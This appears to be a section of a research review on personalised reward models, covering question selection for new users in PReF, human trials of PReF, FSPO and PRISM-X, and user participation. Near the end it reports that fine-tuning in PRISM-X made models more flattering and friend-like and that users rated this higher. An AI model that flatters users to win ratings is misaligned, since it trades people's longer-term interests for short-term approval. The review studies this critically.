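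Labelling instructions could also suppress disagreement, as Chen and colleagues suspect happened with the image data in Pick-a-Pic. This is likely in TL;DR too, because OpenAI collected its labels to train one summariser for everybody and so had reason to want a common standard. PRISM's participants chose their own topics and were free to apply their own standards. If instructions were the main cause, personalisation should help more on PRISM. Meta Reward Modeling and VRF both gain slightly less there, but PRISM's new users also supply far fewer comparisons, which could hide the effect.

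*One Adapts to Any* attributes the small gains to scarce feedback. This is plausible for PRISM, where new users supply about four to ten comparisons in the tests by Bose and Lee and their colleagues. The rising curves also support this explanation. But TL;DR's new workers supply 50 comparisons, and the gains are only about one or two points, apart from LoRe's results in its own paper. Training on only 20 workers may also limit the shared features, and more comparisons from a new worker can't correct that.

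TL;DR contains enough labels for a more direct test. Researchers could fit each unseen worker's weights to all the roughly 2,000 comparisons available for adaptation, instead of 50. A much larger gain would mean that the main problem is a shortage of comparisons. If the gain stayed at one or two points, the likelier causes would be weak features, agreement between workers or inconsistent answers. To measure inconsistency, researchers would have to show people the same pair twice and count how often they changed their answers.

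## Choosing questions for new users, and trials with live participants

Tests on recorded data can only use the comparisons that people happened to make. A live system can choose which two responses to show a new user, and the choice matters if that person will answer only ten questions. If 95% of people prefer A to B, a newcomer will probably pick A too, and the system will learn little about how this person differs from others. The answer provides at most 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with up to 1 bit if people split evenly. Even at 1 bit each, ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of user.

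A question is useful when its answer is uncertain because the system doesn't yet know the user's tastes. An even split between the two responses isn't enough. If the responses are almost identical, people may be picking at random, in which case their answers reveal nothing about them.

### How PReF chooses the next question

PReF fits a new user's weights by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Shenfeld and colleagues combine this fit with a rule for choosing comparisons:

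1. Show the user a random pair of responses and record the pick.
2. Fit the weights to all the picks so far.
3. Calculate how uncertain the weights still are.
4. Show the pair whose predicted lead is most uncertain, then return to step 2.

With a single feature, the uncertainty of its weight after k answers is

variance = 1 / [β + p_1(1 − p_1) d_1² + … + p_k(1 − p_k) d_k²]

Here β is the strength of the penalty, d_j is the difference between the two responses in comparison j, and p_j is the probability that the fitted model gives to the user's pick. An answer lowers the variance most when the responses differ a lot and the model can't predict the pick. With several features, a matrix takes the place of the sum and also records whether the errors in different weights are related. If they are unrelated, the score of a candidate pair is

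score = variance_1 × d_1² + … + variance_K × d_K²

The system asks about the pair with the highest score. Shenfeld and colleagues derive this rule from the largest possible error in the predicted lead, given that the true weights lie somewhere in a confidence region around the fitted ones. That error is a constant times the square root of the score. In their theory the constant grows exponentially with the number of features, which makes the guarantee loose, but the constant is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect the choice.

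Suppose the variance is 1 for the weight on length and 0.1 for the weight on warmth:

| Candidate pair | Difference in length | Difference in warmth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs in length | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Differs in warmth | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Differs equally in both | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

All three differences have the same overall size, and the pair that differs only in length scores highest. The user's answer lowers the variance on length from 1 to about 0.8, so the next question should also be about length. Each answer adds at most 0.25 to the bracket in the variance formula, so it would take at least 36 such questions to lower the variance on length to 0.1. If the responses differed by three units instead of one, four questions might be enough.

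PReF starts with equal variances for all features, so a gap like this would appear only after several questions about warmth. A system that started from the population average and spread could have unequal variances from the beginning.

The system can search a pool for the best pair of responses or generate a pair. To generate one, it finds the combination of features with the largest variance, then steers a language model towards one response that scores high on this combination and one that scores low.

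With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't compare the two strategies with real people, who may find some informative pairs hard to judge. In *CRED* (2026), a robotics study with 25 participants, the method of generating pairs affected how mentally demanding people found the task.

### When the answer is already predictable

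PReF's score does not account for how predictable the next answer is. Suppose the fitted weight on length is 3, with a variance of 1. The model then predicts a 95% chance that the user will pick a response that is one unit longer. If they do, the answer adds about 0.045 to the bracket, less than a fifth of the maximum. The variance hardly falls, so the rule may select a similar question again.

Expected information gain avoids this problem by taking into account the possible answers before a question is asked. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) applies it to pairs of interface designs. The system keeps a weight for each training user and asks the question expected to reveal most about which of them the new user resembles. If two training users are equally likely matches and would always make opposite picks, the answer gives 1 bit of information. It gives none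 if both would pick A, or if both would pick at random.

In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose and colleagues measure adaptivity as how often two users who answer a question differently get different next questions. By this measure, PReF's second question isn't adaptive at all, because opposite answers to the first question give weights of the same size with opposite signs, and p(1 − p) is the same for both. Two users with exactly opposite tastes would see the same questions throughout if they started with the same pair. The same questions can identify either taste, so a low adaptivity score doesn't prove that a questionnaire is inefficient.

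### Two trials with new users

Accurately predicting which response a user will pick is only useful if it leads to responses that people like better. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) criticises researchers for assuming that it does. A system that searches for high-scoring responses may find ones that the reward model overrates, so people need to judge the responses themselves.

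Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. (A chart in the appendix shows 25.) Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF chose the first 15 comparisons to learn the volunteer's weights, and the other 15 used random prompts to test the result. Each test comparison paired GPT-4o's answer with a rewrite of it. The system had produced many rewrites with different traits, such as formal or humorous, and selected the one that scored highest under the volunteer's weights.

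The personalised responses won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. The interval is about twice as wide as it would be for the same number of independent judgements, because some volunteers preferred the personalised response almost every time while others were close to indifferent. The reward features came entirely from simulated users with seven pairs of opposite traits, so the features may not have captured what the indifferent volunteers cared about.

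This trial tests the features, questions, rewriting and selection together. It doesn't isolate the benefit of the volunteers' 15 answers, because nobody judged rewrites selected without them. If most people like confident responses, for example, a confident rewrite could beat GPT-4o's default for nearly everybody. A third set of responses, selected from the same rewrites by a reward model that ignores who the user is, would have measured what the 15 answers added.

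Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) tested few-shot preference optimisation (*FSPO*), in which a language model reads a new user's comparisons in its prompt and then writes a response for that person. FSPO has no separate reward model. During training, the model sees some of a simulated person's comparisons and learns to make the response that person picked in another comparison more probable. As in Meta Reward Modeling, each person is a separate task.

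The FSPO researchers recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person answered nine fixed comparisons, then judged 11 pairs in which one response came from FSPO. Nine answers allow only 512 possible patterns, so the researchers could generate the responses in advance. FSPO won 68.2 ± 1.93% of comparisons with the original Llama model and 72.3 ± 1.34% of those with a version fine-tuned on varied example responses.

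Singh and colleagues don't explain the ± figures, which are too small to be 95% confidence intervals. Even if all 550 judgements had been comparisons with the original model, a 95% interval would be about ±3.9 points, and it would be wider if participants differed as much as PReF's volunteers did. The win rates are still clearly above 50%.

FSPO's human trial also tested a whole system, and it didn't include a user-blind model trained on pooled preferences. FSPO's own simulations, which included one, suggest that much of the gain needs no information about the user. With GPT-4o as the judge, the user-blind model beat the original Llama model 72.4% of the time, while FSPO with eight comparisons per user beat the original 82.6% of the time. About two thirds of FSPO's gain over a 50% win rate was therefore available without personalisation. With only four comparisons per user, FSPO won 72.1%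 of the time, no better than the user-blind model.

Singh and colleagues also report 82.8% accuracy on PRISM's recorded comparisons, compared with 61.7% for a user-blind model. This 21-point gain is about twice the largest gain in the previous section, but they don't report how many users they tested or how many comparisons each user made. I wouldn't rely on the result without a replication.

### A larger trial with returning users

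The trial that comes closest to isolating personalisation didn't include new users. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited PRISM participants back two years after they had rated responses, and 530 took part. Each person held conversations with four models without knowing which was which:

- a Llama model with 8 billion parameters;
- the same model after user-blind fine-tuning on PRISM's pooled preferences;
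- the same model after P-DPO training, with the participant's own embedding;
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

In each of four rounds, participants picked the best of four responses to their opening prompt. They chose P-DPO in 31.8% of rounds, the user-blind fine-tune in 28.5%, the original model in 22.0% and the prompted model in 17.7%. The difference between the first two was borderline (p = 0.054 after correction for multiple tests). On a 100-point scale, participants rated conversations with P-DPO 1.46 points higher than those with the user-blind fine-tune, a small but statistically significant difference.

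Converting the fitted odds into win rates makes them comparable with the other trials. P-DPO would beat the original model about 59% of the time and the user-blind fine-tune about 53% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on other people's preferences. P-DPO and the user-blind fine-tune started from the same model and used the same data, so comparing them is a much better test of user-specific parameters than comparing P-DPO with an untrained model.

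| Trial | Participants | Comparison system | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 28 new users, 15 chosen questions | GPT-4o | 67% (57.4% to 76.6%) | Whole system |
| FSPO | 50 new users, 9 fixed questions | Original Llama model | 68.2 ± 1.93% | Whole system |
| FSPO | The same 50 users | Llama fine-tuned on example responses | 72.3 ± 1.34% | Whole system |
| PRISM-X | 530 seen users, ratings from 2023 | User-blind fine-tune | About 53%, borderline | Mainly the user embedding |

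Kirk and colleagues didn't test P-DPO's generic embedding on people outside PRISM, though they could have recruited some. A method that asks new users well-chosen questions might learn more about them than P-DPO learned about seen users from a few old conversations, so the result for seen users isn't a strict upper limit for new ones.

They also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. The simulations ranked the four models in nearly the same order as people did, but predicted individuals poorly. Even when given a participant's actual conversations, GPT-4o picked that person's favourite model only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. This is a reason to be cautious about PReF's 60% saving, which depends on how well simulated users represent individuals.

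### Whether people answer, and whether their answers last

The trials recruited people who had agreed to answer questions, so they don't show how many ordinary users would. Answering can require a lot of reading. FSPO's responses average about 250 words, so nine pairs would take around 19 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. PReF's volunteers had less to read, because each response was a single short paragraph.

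People will answer long questionnaires for money. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, paid $20 an hour for an intake survey that took a median of 26 minutes, and 992 people took part in the five-day study that followed. Participation can be much lower in daily life. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of personalised health messages, 93 people enrolled, 54 completed at least one daily assessment and 28 filled in the final questionnaire. Neither study collected comparisons to train a reward model, but many users will probably skip a product's questions if they aren't paid to answer them.

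On a 100-point scale, PRISM-X participants gave an average approval score of 74.2 to methods that use deliberate input, such as ratings, and 52.5 to methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history. They had already volunteered to rate AI responses twice, so other people may be less enthusiastic about giving such input.

An alternative is to learn from questions that users already want answered. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), the user asks the chatbot a series of questions and picks one of two answers each time. The analysis assumes that each person has a single uninterrupted session and that their preferences stay fixed throughout, whereas users of a real product come back for months.

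Some evidence suggests that broad preferences last that long. Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own 2023 descriptions of ideal AI behaviour, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. But someone who still wants "clear and honest answers" can pick a different response to the same prompt than they did before.

Individual judgements were less consistent. Participants both rated and ranked the four conversations in each round, and the two measures agreed on the favourite in 68.8% of rounds. Ignoring ties, they put nearly four in five pairs of models in the same order. If the errors in the two measures were independent, each would reverse about 12% of pairs, far fewer than the 35% calculated for PRISM in the previous section. But participants gave both judgements in the same sitting and could remember the first, so this probably understates how often they would change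 their minds a week later.

Early picks may also be a poor guide to later satisfaction. In PRISM-X, fine-tuning made the models more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and participants rated conversations with these traits higher. Kirk and colleagues warn that such traits may harm people in the longer term. A new user's first ten answers could train a reward model to favour responses that are pleasant in a short test.

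A trial over several weeks would need a control group. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, which tested memory and survey summaries instead of reward models, people's views of the AI's usefulness and competence changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. If satisfaction rose after a product introduced personal weights, repeated use alone might explain the increase.

### Evidence from deployed assistants

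A search found no published results on per-user reward models in deployed assistants. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) reports a live test in the AI search of RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, but the reward appears to be the same for every user. The test assigned users to groups by ID, with 10% of traffic in each.

The same design would work for new users. A product could randomly assign new accounts to either a generic embedding or a short questionnaire followed by fitted weights, then compare satisfaction after a month. The questionnaire group's results should include people who skip the questions or leave because of them. Otherwise, the questionnaire could appear to help only because the more patient users completed it.
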